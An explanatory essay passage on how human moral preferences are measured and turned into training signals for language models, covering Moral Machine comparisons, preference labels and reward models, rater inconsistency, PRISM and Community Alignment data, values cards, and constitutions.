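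Awad and colleagues had partly modest aims. They wanted to start a "global conversation", and told policymakers that the data was not the final word and that they did not have to follow public opinion. They thought a government that refuses to favour children should at least be ready to explain its decision when a car kills a child. But they had also subtitled their manuscript "40 Million Decisions and the Path to Universal Machine Ethics" and wrote of making sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences", so other researchers could easily take their averages as a target.

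### Language models and the 2018 averages

Many researchers now compare language models with these averages. According to *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026), one team translated 1,000 such dilemmas into more than 100 languages. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), Takemoto tested 75 model configurations on thousands of dilemmas each and calculated the same nine effects for every model. Takemoto measured the distance between each model's nine numbers and the human ones, treating a smaller distance as better alignment with human preferences. A model ten times larger was typically about 21% closer.

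In the earlier study of 52 models, bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that many models shared people's main preferences but exaggerated them. GPT-4's effects were above 0.9 for saving humans over pets and for saving larger groups over smaller ones. Newer versions of a model weren't reliably closer to people's preferences than older ones.

This measure counts equal treatment as an error. Suppose a model matched the human averages exactly on species, numbers, law and the other features of the situation, but ignored age, status, fitness and gender, as most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted. Using the rounded human effects, its distance would be the square root of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1², or about 0.62. The closest of the 52 models, a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, has roughly the same distance. To reach zero, a model would have to copy the volunteers' preference for executives over homeless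 people, which those same volunteers mostly rejected when they could answer with a slider.

Some of the measured preferences came from how the dilemmas were presented. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an earlier test by Takemoto and found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed most of one small model's apparent values. The model was mainly choosing by label, and it appeared to clearly prefer the elderly because the program that generated the dilemmas had put the elderly option under "Case 1" about three times as often as the young one. Oh and Demberg corrected this and tried 16 versions of the prompt. The steadiest model they tested this way, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer to all 16 in only 12.6% of dilemmas. It dates from 2024, and larger models were generally steadier, so current ones may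 do better. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) proposes checking first whether a model's choices fit any consistent order. A model that puts fairness above loyalty and loyalty above authority should also put fairness above authority, and if it doesn't, it has no consistent ranking to compare with a human one.

Language models also sometimes refuse to choose, and researchers usually discard these refusals. In Oh and Demberg's replication, about a fifth of the answers picked neither case, and the standard scoring leaves such answers out. Typically the model wrote that it could not choose because people would die either way. Oh and Demberg considered this a good response in principle, but one of their prompts told models never to start an answer with "I", to stop them from avoiding the choice. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025)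 also reports frequent refusals. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), a study of altruism, every model always chose the balanced option over the selfish and selfless ones, so the researchers removed the balanced option.

Other researchers have added options instead. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 307 dilemmas from film plots and scenarios about AI systems, and gave each one a compromise and an option that reframed the conflict. People chose one of these additions about 60% of the time, at nearly the same rate whether a person or GPT-5 had written them. The 15 models chose the additions 41% of the time when a person had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had. The two sets covered different dilemmas, so the gap may not be entirely due to who wrote the options. But it suggests that researchers who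 add a third option to make a test fairer should also check whether a person or a model wrote it.

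## Preference labels used to train language models

Like volunteers on the Moral Machine, raters who label chatbot responses usually choose between two options. The volunteers knew they were choosing who would live, while the raters compare two pieces of writing that may differ mainly in length or layout. But the raters' choices have more direct consequences, because developers use them to change how a language model writes.

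### From the prompt to the stored label

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Should I tell my mother the real reason I missed her birthday?" and the developer sends this prompt to a rater for labelling. The rater doesn't know who asked the question or what the real reason was. Gaps like this cause many disagreements between raters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several raters had labelled each pair of responses. About a fifth of the disagreements they examined arose partly because the prompt could mean more than one thing. For example, a user told the model to pretend to be a database server. In one response the model introduced itself as a server, while in the other it displayed a command prompt and asked what to do next.

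The model then writes two responses to the question about the birthday. Response A recommends telling the truth gently, and response B says a harmless excuse could spare the mother's feelings. A third response might have asked what the reason was, but the rater can't choose a response the model didn't write, and she usually can't reject both A and B.

The rater also has a guideline, which might say to prefer the more helpful response unless it could cause harm, so her label is not quite a personal preference. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that raters mostly judge whether a response meets criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A rater who cares little about honesty may still choose the more honest response if the guideline stresses honesty, and the label doesn't show that she set her own view aside.

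A rater has to weigh honesty against kindness, and perhaps against length and tone, before choosing a response. She puts these qualities on a common scale in her head, and the label records only the result. Some forms record the strength of the preference too. MultiPref, for example, asked raters whether the better response was slightly or significantly better. Labels can also reflect things that have little to do with quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that judgements vary with fatigue, instructions and interface design, and that raters may prefer a long answer or a fluent wrong one. It recommends controlling for length, checking facts and giving raters regular calibration tasks.

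The stored record leaves out most of these circumstances. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the datasets available to researchers typically contain the prompt, the responses and the label, often with a timestamp. They don't reliably identify the rater, and they rarely show how long she had been working or what she had just read. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that raters under sustained strain may come to reward different responses. If many raters work under the same conditions, their labels could all shift the same way, and averaging wouldn't remove the error. The paper proposes tests of this hypothesis but doesn't report any measured effect. A developer who didn't record working conditions can't check later whether they affected the labels.

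When several raters label the same pair, developers commonly keep only the majority's choice. They may also drop pairs that caused a lot of disagreement, as in the first release of HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels and found that raters clearly disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Among the disagreements they classified, length played a part in about four in ten, and errors in the responses in 14% for MultiPref and 24% for HelpSteer2. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from differences in taste or interpretation, and discarding the minority's labels removes information about what people want.

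### From labels to rewards

A reward model has to turn these labels into scores. Most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two responses, and the probability is the logistic function of the difference between them. Adding 10 to every reward would leave all the predictions the same, so a reward of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with another reward. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible.

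If 60 of 100 raters choose A, the odds in its favour are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.41, so a reward gap of about 0.41 fits these labels.

Very different groups of raters could produce this split. In one group, 60 people firmly believe in telling the truth and 40 firmly believe in sparing the mother's feelings. In another, all 100 people are nearly indifferent, and each has a 60% chance of clicking A each time they see the pair. If everyone labels the pair once, the developer gets about 60 clicks for A and 40 for B from either group, and calculates the same gap. No analysis of these counts can distinguish the two groups. Asking everyone a second time would distinguish them, because all the firm believers would repeat their answer, while only about 52% of the indifferent raters would (0.6² + 0.4²).

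The difference matters once the developer trains the language model on the rewards. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from how the model wrote before this training, and a setting called β controls the penalty's strength. If the model was equally likely to write A or B before, then at the theoretical optimum it becomes e^(gap/β) times as likely to write A as B, where the gap is A's reward minus B's.

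| Raters who chose A | Reward gap | A's share of the two answers, β = 1 | A's share of the two answers, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 75% | over 99.9% |

With β at 1, the model would reproduce the raters' split. With β at 0.1, a common choice, it would 98% of the time give the answer that 60% of raters chose. This would matter little to the raters if they were all nearly indifferent, but if they belonged to two camps, 40% of people would almost never get the answer they firmly prefer.

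This arithmetic assumes that the developer keeps every label. After a majority vote, the developer would record only that A won, and the 40 raters who chose B would have no influence. But keeping every label may not help much in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority votes and others on all the individual labels. With both kinds, the gap between the two responses' scores was about as large on disputed pairs as on pairs where raters agreed. The gap should be smaller on disputed pairs, so the researchers tested whether they could use it to find them. Given one disputed and one agreed pair from MultiPref, they could identify the disputed one only 44% of the time using the model trained on all labels, which is worse than chance.

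### Rewards with a spread

A distributional reward model predicts a range of rewards for each response, usually as an average and a spread. A large spread predicts that people will disagree about the response. In the same test on MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues' best distributional model picked out the disputed pair 62% of the time, which is a real improvement but still far from reliable. It was about as accurate as ordinary models at predicting which response raters would choose. A developer could use the spread to remove disputed pairs from training, or to teach the language model to ask a question or offer both views.

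Preference labels alone don't determine the spread. In these models, the chance that raters prefer A depends on the gap between the averages divided by the combined spread. A gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 predicts a 60% split, and so does a gap of 2.5 with a spread of 10. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that two more labels per response are enough to determine the spread, one for whether the response exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. For example, if the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 84% of people think a response exceeds the low one and 16% the high one, its average is 0 and its spread is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the average is still 0 but the spread is 2. The experiments derived these labels from scores given by other reward models or AI judges, so it isn't yet clear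 how well the method works with human judgments.

An average and a spread also can't distinguish two opposed camps from a wide range of mild opinions. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that when several people rate the same response, their ratings often form clusters or gather at opposite ends of the scale. The paper's model can predict more than one peak in the ratings, and does so more often for responses that divided the raters. Other statisticians describe the raters instead of the responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of these methods, says that a common approach gives each rater a single number for how reliably they choose and uses it in every context. A rater who is careful about code and careless about poems would get one middling number for both.

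These methods mostly delay the loss of information rather than prevent it. The training algorithm still needs one number for each response the language model writes. The developer must decide whether that number should be the average score, the least satisfied group's score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed to respect diverse views can reduce several acceptable answers to one target.

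### Whether preferences stand for values

Most of this work is about how to combine preferences, and much less of it is about how preferences relate to values. Most of the papers Smart and colleagues reviewed used preferences as a stand-in for values without defining values. The coders found that 87% relied on utility maximisation, the economic idea that a person's choices can be modelled as pursuing the highest possible score. About two-thirds described values only in "thin" terms, as something to calculate, and 3% gave a "thick" description of what a value means in the lives of particular people.

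Some of these shares are more reliable than others. The coders agreed only 53% of the time on whether a description was thin or thick, and 57% of the time on whether a paper says that AI should follow human values. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but the rates they list for 15 questions average about 70%. Even the high rates partly reflect chance. The review found that 90% of papers treat values as measurable, and two coders who each answered "yes" at random for 90% of papers would agree 82% of the time. The actual coders agreed 89% of the time. The main finding, that most of these papers say little about what values are, is easy to believe, but a second team might get noticeably different percentages.

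The sample also ends in 2024, and Smart and colleagues ranked the 576 candidate papers by citations, which favours older ones. Much of the research on disagreement among raters came out later, so the review describes the field's early assumptions better than the current debate.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Even if preferences are a fair stand-in for values, a rater may not have a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some labels are like the survey answers that Converse called non-attitudes, and that raters construct other labels on the spot. They looked for contradictions in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses in conversations they had started themselves. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests.

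Ghafouri and colleagues counted a contradiction when one person's scores for two nearly identical items differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In their main analysis of PRISM, this happened in 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%. In an appendix, they checked a much larger pool of pairs and found 55%, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted.

They then read 44 contradictions in which someone had given different scores to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 contradictions as non-attitudes, because they saw nothing in the response to have a view about. They attributed 14 to preferences constructed on the spot. For example, one person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model both 87 and 54, and might have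 found it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Some contradictions may also have arisen because PRISM participants often saw responses from several models side by side, and a plain greeting might deserve a lower score next to a warmer one.

In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same request twice, so the researchers compared requests with similar meanings. For pairs judged equivalent, 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. The comparison covers only seven pairs of requests, three of them equivalent, and a single researcher decided how the requests in each pair should compare.

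Filtering out inconsistent raters appears to have reversed the majority's verdict on harm for about 11% of the 150 requests in PluriHarms, though the most quoted result from Ghafouri and colleagues is 18.6%. They repeatedly drew panels of five raters and took a majority vote. Their appendix reports that 17 verdicts changed when the panels included only the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 when they included only the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to come from adding the two counts together.

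The measure of consistency behind this result is also questionable. It compares how much a rater's scores vary across different requests on one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across a random selection of requests. It doesn't test whether raters give repeated or equivalent requests the same score. A rater who considers one privacy request harmless and another dangerous therefore looks less consistent than one who gives every privacy request a 95. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters judged requests to be 13 points more harmful on average, a gap that Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. Some of the raters they would filter out may just have been making finer distinctions.

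The repeated and equivalent items are better evidence that ordinary raters can contradict themselves by a wide margin. Developers probably can't avoid this by hiring different people, because age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of the variation in how consistent raters were. Ghafouri and colleagues don't want to abandon human feedback. They concede that many comparisons probably rest on stable preferences, especially those where one response is clearly better. They also concede that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters produces better reward models. They suggest that developers at least have raters label a small set of items twice.

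### Hard choices

A perfectly consistent rater might still think that neither response is better and that they aren't equally good. Raz would call the responses incommensurable, and a reward, like any single score, can't represent this. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Kangyu Wang argues that labels can't reveal such cases either. The label is the same whether a rater who clicks A prefers it, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and decided by thinking it over.

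Wang thinks a "can't compare" button wouldn't solve the problem because few people can reliably tell "can't compare" apart from "equally good" or "not sure". Philosophers could make the distinction, but a small group of experts wouldn't represent the public. A developer could instead improve A slightly and ask again, just as one might add a little to the salary in the choice between law and music. But a rater who still can't choose may simply not have noticed the improvement.

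Wang proposes using several reward models that weigh the same values slightly differently, and treating a choice as settled only if they all rank the same option first. Suppose option A scores 9 for honesty and 4 for kindness, while option B scores 5 and 8.5. A model that gives honesty 60% of the weight ranks A first, by 7.0 to 6.4. One that gives kindness 60% ranks B first, by 7.1 to 6.0. If the developer raises A's kindness score to 4.5, the models still rank the options differently, as they should if the choice is hard. Wang hasn't tested the idea and expects it to be slower and more expensive than using one model. Someone would also have to decide which weights are reasonable enough to include.

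The objection is weaker for chatbots than it first appears, because a reward ranks responses, not the options in a user's life. If a user can't decide between a career in law and one in music, the highest reward may go to a response that acknowledges the choice is hard and helps the user think about it. Wang accepts that language models can produce such responses, and aims the argument mainly at systems that make decisions themselves, such as the software in a self-driving car. Older computer programs couldn't recognise hard choices either, and people used them without complaint. The problem becomes more serious as developers build systems that act in more settings and with less supervision.

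Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more broadly against treating preferences as the basis of alignment. People usually prefer something for a reason, and a label without the reason is a poor guide to new situations. If the rater chose A because she thinks lying to family is wrong, she would probably also object to lying to a sister. If she chose it because B was too long, her label is no evidence of how she would judge that lie. Citing Espeland and Stevens on commensuration, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, puts the results on a common scale where possible, and then decides. Such a model could leave a comparison blank when the results can't be put on a common scale.

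Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to pooling labels as if they were votes for what is good. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes out copyrighted stories, but this doesn't settle whether a company should offer one. If most raters fail to recognise an antisemitic trope, a majority vote will label it harmless. They would instead have the people affected negotiate standards for each role that AI systems play, such as assistant. Wang replies that the standards for a role can also conflict, so the hard choices remain.

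Neither critique rules out rewards altogether. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that when people buy groceries or check maths homework, they are usually willing to trade one value off against another, so a single score for that task can be adequate. They also think that developers already train models to meet the standards of a role, but misdescribe this as learning human preferences.

### How far a rough signal goes

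Many engineers would reply that the labels only have to be good enough. In Ghafouri and colleagues' account of this view, raters' inconsistencies average out over large datasets, and better statistical models can correct for much of what remains. Checking labels thoroughly is expensive, and human feedback may matter less as developers train models on tasks whose answers a computer can verify.

In 2022 OpenAI reported that raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human demonstrations and preference labels to answers from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger but hadn't had this training. Careless labels need not prevent such a gain. If 70 of 100 raters see that answer A is better than answer B and the other 30 click at random, about 85 will choose A. The random clicks narrow the gap in reward between the two answers, but A still gets the higher reward.

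Random clicks do less damage than a bias that most raters share. OpenAI's comparison also relied on raters to judge the results, so it couldn't detect anything that raters tend to overlook. A model can become much more useful by learning to follow instructions, even if its rewards don't represent anyone's values on questions that divide people. The engineers' reply is convincing where one answer is plainly better, but it has little bearing on moral questions such as whether to lie to one's mother.

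### AI judges and weighted rubrics

When a language model replaces the human rater, its labels can go into the same Bradley–Terry formula. Those labels still reflect a trade-off between honesty and kindness, which the model's training determines.

Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner on 74% of the pairs in MultiPref where raters disagreed and 73% of those where they agreed. In HelpSteer2, the figures were 57% and 65%. When raters disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. For ambiguous prompts, it gave an average score of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to those that asked the user to clarify. These judges date from 2024, and current ones may have different preferences. But a developer who trains on such verdicts adopts the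 judge's trade-off between answering and asking for clarification, often without having chosen it.

A written constitution makes the principles public, but not how the model weighs them. Wang notes that developers who use this method still settle the trade-offs between principles during training, when they reduce everything to a single reward. Someone can read that a model should be both honest and kind without learning which takes priority in the case of the missed birthday.

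Weighted rubrics make the trade-off explicit. The developer lists criteria, assigns points to each and adds up the points a response earns, instead of asking which response is better. In *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI's test of medical answers, doctors wrote the criteria and set the points, and a language model checks which criteria each answer meets. Fang and colleagues use a similar weighted sum to combine a judge's scores for separate qualities into one reward.

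Like the composite scores in law school rankings, a rubric's scores depend on its weights. A rubric for answers to a parent's question about a child's medicine might give 4 points for the correct dose, 3 for a warning about the daily maximum and 3 for a clear, reassuring tone. An answer with the wrong dose that meets the other two criteria would get 6 points and beat a curt answer that gives only the correct dose, which would get 4. If the correct dose were worth 7 points, the curt answer would win. A doctor can see these weights and object to them, whereas preference labels would spread a similar trade-off across thousands of clicks, where nobody could read it off.

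The doctor might also object to adding up the scores, and insist that an answer with the wrong dose should fail whatever its tone. With separate scores, the developer can apply such a rule before adding up the points. This works well for a dose, which a pharmacist can look up. A criterion such as "respects the user's values" still requires a judgement about what counts as a pass, and in most cases a language model will make it.

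## PRISM and other datasets that keep more context

Unlike most preference datasets, PRISM links each rating to a description of the person who gave it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and asked them about themselves before they rated anything.

Participants gave the usual details, such as age and education, and described their ethnicity and religion in their own words. They wrote briefly about their values. They also imagined instructing an AI model and wrote two to five sentences on how it should always behave. Finally, they used sliders to rate how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity.

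Next, the researchers asked each person to hold six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something people in their community would disagree on. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. After continuing with the highest-scoring model, the participant rated possible reasons for the choice and commented on the whole conversation. Participants had no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so their scores are closer to personal preferences than most preference labels are.

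PRISM contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers, linked by a pseudonymous code to the rater's profile and statements. A researcher who finds a low score for an answer about abortion can look up the rater's religion and what the rater wanted from AI in general. What raters called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they gave after a conversation, but this may be partly due to the topics, the models and the design of the task.

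The profiles also show who benefits when a particular group chooses the model. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of 100 Americans, used each group's ratings to choose a model, and measured how much other people liked it. Compared with representative groups, all-white groups tended to choose models that the population as a whole liked more but people who weren't white liked less. Without the profiles, a developer would have seen only the higher average. No choice of model would have pleased most people, since even the most popular one in the American sample had only a 45% chance of ranking first when it appeared.

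PRISM's participants are still English-speaking online workers, and they skew white, Western and educated. Because they chose their own topics, few of them rated answers to the same question, so a difference between two people's scores may come from their having had different conversations. The researchers did find some near-identical prompts, such as seven religious and seven irreligious people asking whether God exists, and people's preferences still differed when the question was the same. Detailed profiles also make participants easier to identify, so the terms of use forbid attempts to identify them.

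### One word, several demands

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read all 1,500 statements about how AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of people, and no other value reached 25%. Most of those who asked for it wrote only a word such as "factual" or "accurate". Among those who said more, some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, while others wanted the consensus of experts, with sources. A smaller group trusted scientific procedures such as peer review. Others wanted unpopular facts, free of "political correctness". These demands can conflict in a single answer. One participant asked a chatbot about the safety of COVID vaccines and thought its accurate replies were propaganda.

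People disagreed on other matters. Of those who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Of those who mentioned guardrails (limits on what a chatbot will discuss or do), 65% wanted them and 23% objected. Many people also wrote a rule with an exception, such as that AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked", which a choice between two answers can't record. However, the question partly encouraged such distinctions by asking whether AI should behave differently in professional work and in storytelling.

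Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't count how many people held each idea of truth, so the study can't show how often the demands would clash. The statements averaged 40 words and probably reflect whatever came to mind first. Two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The 49% also includes everyone who mentioned truth in a single category, but the researchers still have the original sentences and could divide it.

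They also checked 50 of the conversations. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two conversations, the participant preferred the answer with the most errors. A reward model trained on those two ratings would learn to favour errors, regardless of what the participants had written about truth.

### Answers nobody could choose

Raters can choose only among the answers they are shown, and PRISM's answers were more alike than one would expect from 21 models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one. If all four answers are secular, a religious rater picks the best of them, and her label looks like a preference for secular answers.

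To see how common this is, the team, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers that leaned towards tradition, secular reasoning, security or self-expression. Opinions varied widely in every country. But when 21 language models answered the same questions in English, they nearly always leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. Their range of answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

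Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn other values from PRISM's answers. They had GPT-4o pick whichever answer came closer to a given value, such as tradition, and trained models on its picks. The trained models expressed the value more than the originals did only about as often as chance would predict. When the team replaced PRISM's answers with sets from a single model told to write four responses representing "diverse values", success rates rose to between 70% and 90%. GPT-4o both picked the answers and graded the results, so the experiment shows what models can learn from the data but not that users would like the outcome.

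The team used this method to build a larger dataset, Community Alignment:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Raters' own explanations | Usually one per conversation | For 44% of comparisons |

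When ten or more people judge the same four answers, a researcher can see how they divide on a particular question, which is rarely possible with PRISM. The explanations help distinguish raters who chose an answer for its moral position from those who liked its tone. But the method still relies on a language model to determine which differences count as diverse. When Zhang and colleagues tested it, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, which still left people with traditional views no such answer to choose in 40% of sets.

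### What to do with disagreement

Once developers know who disagrees, they have to decide how to combine the ratings. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings.

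Raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases, but the study counted any difference on a five-point scale as disagreement, and each answer had about three raters. Three people choosing at random would differ 96% of the time by that measure. The differences between groups are more informative. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe odds and not points on the scale. People also gave a toxic rating to 20.8% of the answers they rated emotionally aware.

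Ali and colleagues then trained seven small models on the toxicity ratings, combining them in five ways:

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal. Part of the gain may come from having more data, since requiring full agreement throws away most of the answers. But averaging, which also leaves one rating per answer, did almost as well as keeping them all, so the benefit may come mainly from recording degrees of toxicity. In a separate test, five-point ratings did 22% better than yes-or-no ones, although the yes-or-no version also dropped everyone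 who answered "neutral".

The choice of raters had a smaller effect. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by a further 0.035. GPT-4o-mini graded all these results by one standard of toxicity, so the results don't show whether each group would have found the answers less toxic.

People disagree even when they only have to say which values a text expresses. For *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 Americans annotated 5,211 posts from X for 19 values such as equality, tradition and humility. Everyone who saw the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" thought it expressed concern for others and had nothing to do with tradition. They disagreed about whether it expressed humility, perhaps because some took it as a reminder not to judge strangers quickly.

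The average correlation between two people's rankings of the values in a post was only 0.201, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. All the raters had completed a short training and passed a test. The measure understates agreement because most posts express few values, so a small difference can reorder the list, and because it leaves out cases where two people agreed that a post expressed no values. Still, carelessness is unlikely to explain all the disagreement, because for eight of the 19 values, how strongly people held a value predicted how much of it they saw in the posts.

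### Values cards and the moral graph

Some researchers store values as text from the start. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, begin with a message that a chatbot might receive, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what to do. A separate chatbot then interviews participants about what an AI should pay attention to when it answers the message.

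A participant may begin with a slogan such as "pro-choice". The interviewer tries to find the values behind it, using the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use to make choices and that aren't merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may want it to be open and quiet enough for a real conversation, but only the second criterion reflects what the person cares about. In the abortion case, "pro-choice" might become the criterion of whether an answer helps the girl find actions that affirm her autonomy. The process records such criteria on a "values card".

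Participants then compare two cards and judge which value is wiser for that situation. Their judgements form a "moral graph", in which each link runs from one value to one they judged wiser in a stated context, so autonomy could rank above the advice of elders in one conversation and below it in another. An auditor can read the cards and see which ones people judged wiser.

In a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive prompts, 89% of participants felt well represented. The same share thought the final graph was fair, even if others hadn't judged their own value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest without anyone naming those people as experts. The approval is impressive for such a divisive subject, but it concerns the process, and Klingefjord and colleagues left training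 a model to future work.

The definition of a value also excludes some of what people believe. Following a religious leader's word counts as a rule rather than a value. The matching card is about whether the answer can help the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience. It leaves out the leader's religious authority, which is what matters to some believers. The Orme Dam planners made a similar mistake when they interpreted a refusal to sell as a bid for a higher price. The graph also records which value people found wiser, but not why.

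### Constitutions and the training signal

Written constitutions are less detailed, but developers already use them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of values stored as plain text: Anthropic's constitutional method and OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how OpenAI's models should behave. Anthropic has also tried a "collective" constitution, for which Americans proposed principles online and voted on each other's. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that the statements with broad support included "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun". Two people can vote for either statement and mean different things by it, and neither statement helps a model decide what to tell the girl.

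Edelman and colleagues add that plain text doesn't distinguish a lasting value from a political slogan, and that developers have to keep patching vague principles when they fail in new situations. For example, a moderation system with a rule against slurs might ban members of a minority for using a word they have reclaimed. Edelman and colleagues favour structured approaches like the moral graph, whose three creators all helped write the critique, but they admit that these approaches are still mostly theoretical. Developers can also address part of the criticism by writing longer constitutions with reasons and examples, though this gives the model more to weigh.

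Training removes more of the detail. Suppose a principle is to be honest unless the truth would cause serious harm. The reward model receives only the model's choice between two responses, so the qualification about harm has an effect only where it changes that choice. Unlike with a set of anonymous labels, though, the principle itself is still on record, so a developer who finds that it works badly can rewrite it and generate new labels without hiring anyone.

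A developer can also guide a model with text without first turning the text into a label, by placing it at the start of a conversation as a standing instruction. PRISM's participants wrote their statements in this form. The model could then give sources to one person and several points of view to another. But a company still needs a default for the many users who write nothing, and it has to decide which requests to refuse. The model also learned to follow instructions partly through earlier training on rewards.

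### What raters supply

A developer has to decide whom to ask, whether it collects clicks or essays. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that this choice should depend on what the judgements are for. Under "extension", raters apply the developer's judgement to cases its staff have no time for. Under "evidence", they help the developer learn a fact or what a community thinks. Under "authority", they have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the people it affects.

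| What raters supply | Whom to ask | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the developer's judgement | People who judge as the developer would | As error |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | As a sign that someone is wrong |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | As part of the answer |
| Authority | A random, representative group | As a dispute that needs a fair procedure |

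OpenAI's 2022 project, in which raters preferred a small model's outputs to GPT-3's, was a case of extension. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly by how often the applicants agreed with them. Coyne classes Anthropic's work that year as evidence. Its researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them by agreement.

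A developer that mixes these roles creates problems. If it recruits a cross-section of the public and then drops everyone who disagrees with its staff, it no longer learns what the public thinks. It may also present its own decisions as the public's, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering". PRISM's British and American samples could supply evidence about public opinion, but a representative sample has no authority until a developer agrees to be bound by its views. Kirk and colleagues similarly write that participation requires "being asked and being heard".

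Coyne recommends collecting different kinds of judgement in different ways. People with medical knowledge should check a dose, a community should say what offends it, and the developer can choose the chatbot's tone. Coyne would also let a representative group decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election, while accepting that who won is a matter of fact. This example is less convincing, because the group could vote to withhold a well-established fact. Coyne allows that raters' authority may have limits, and well-established facts seem a good place to set one.

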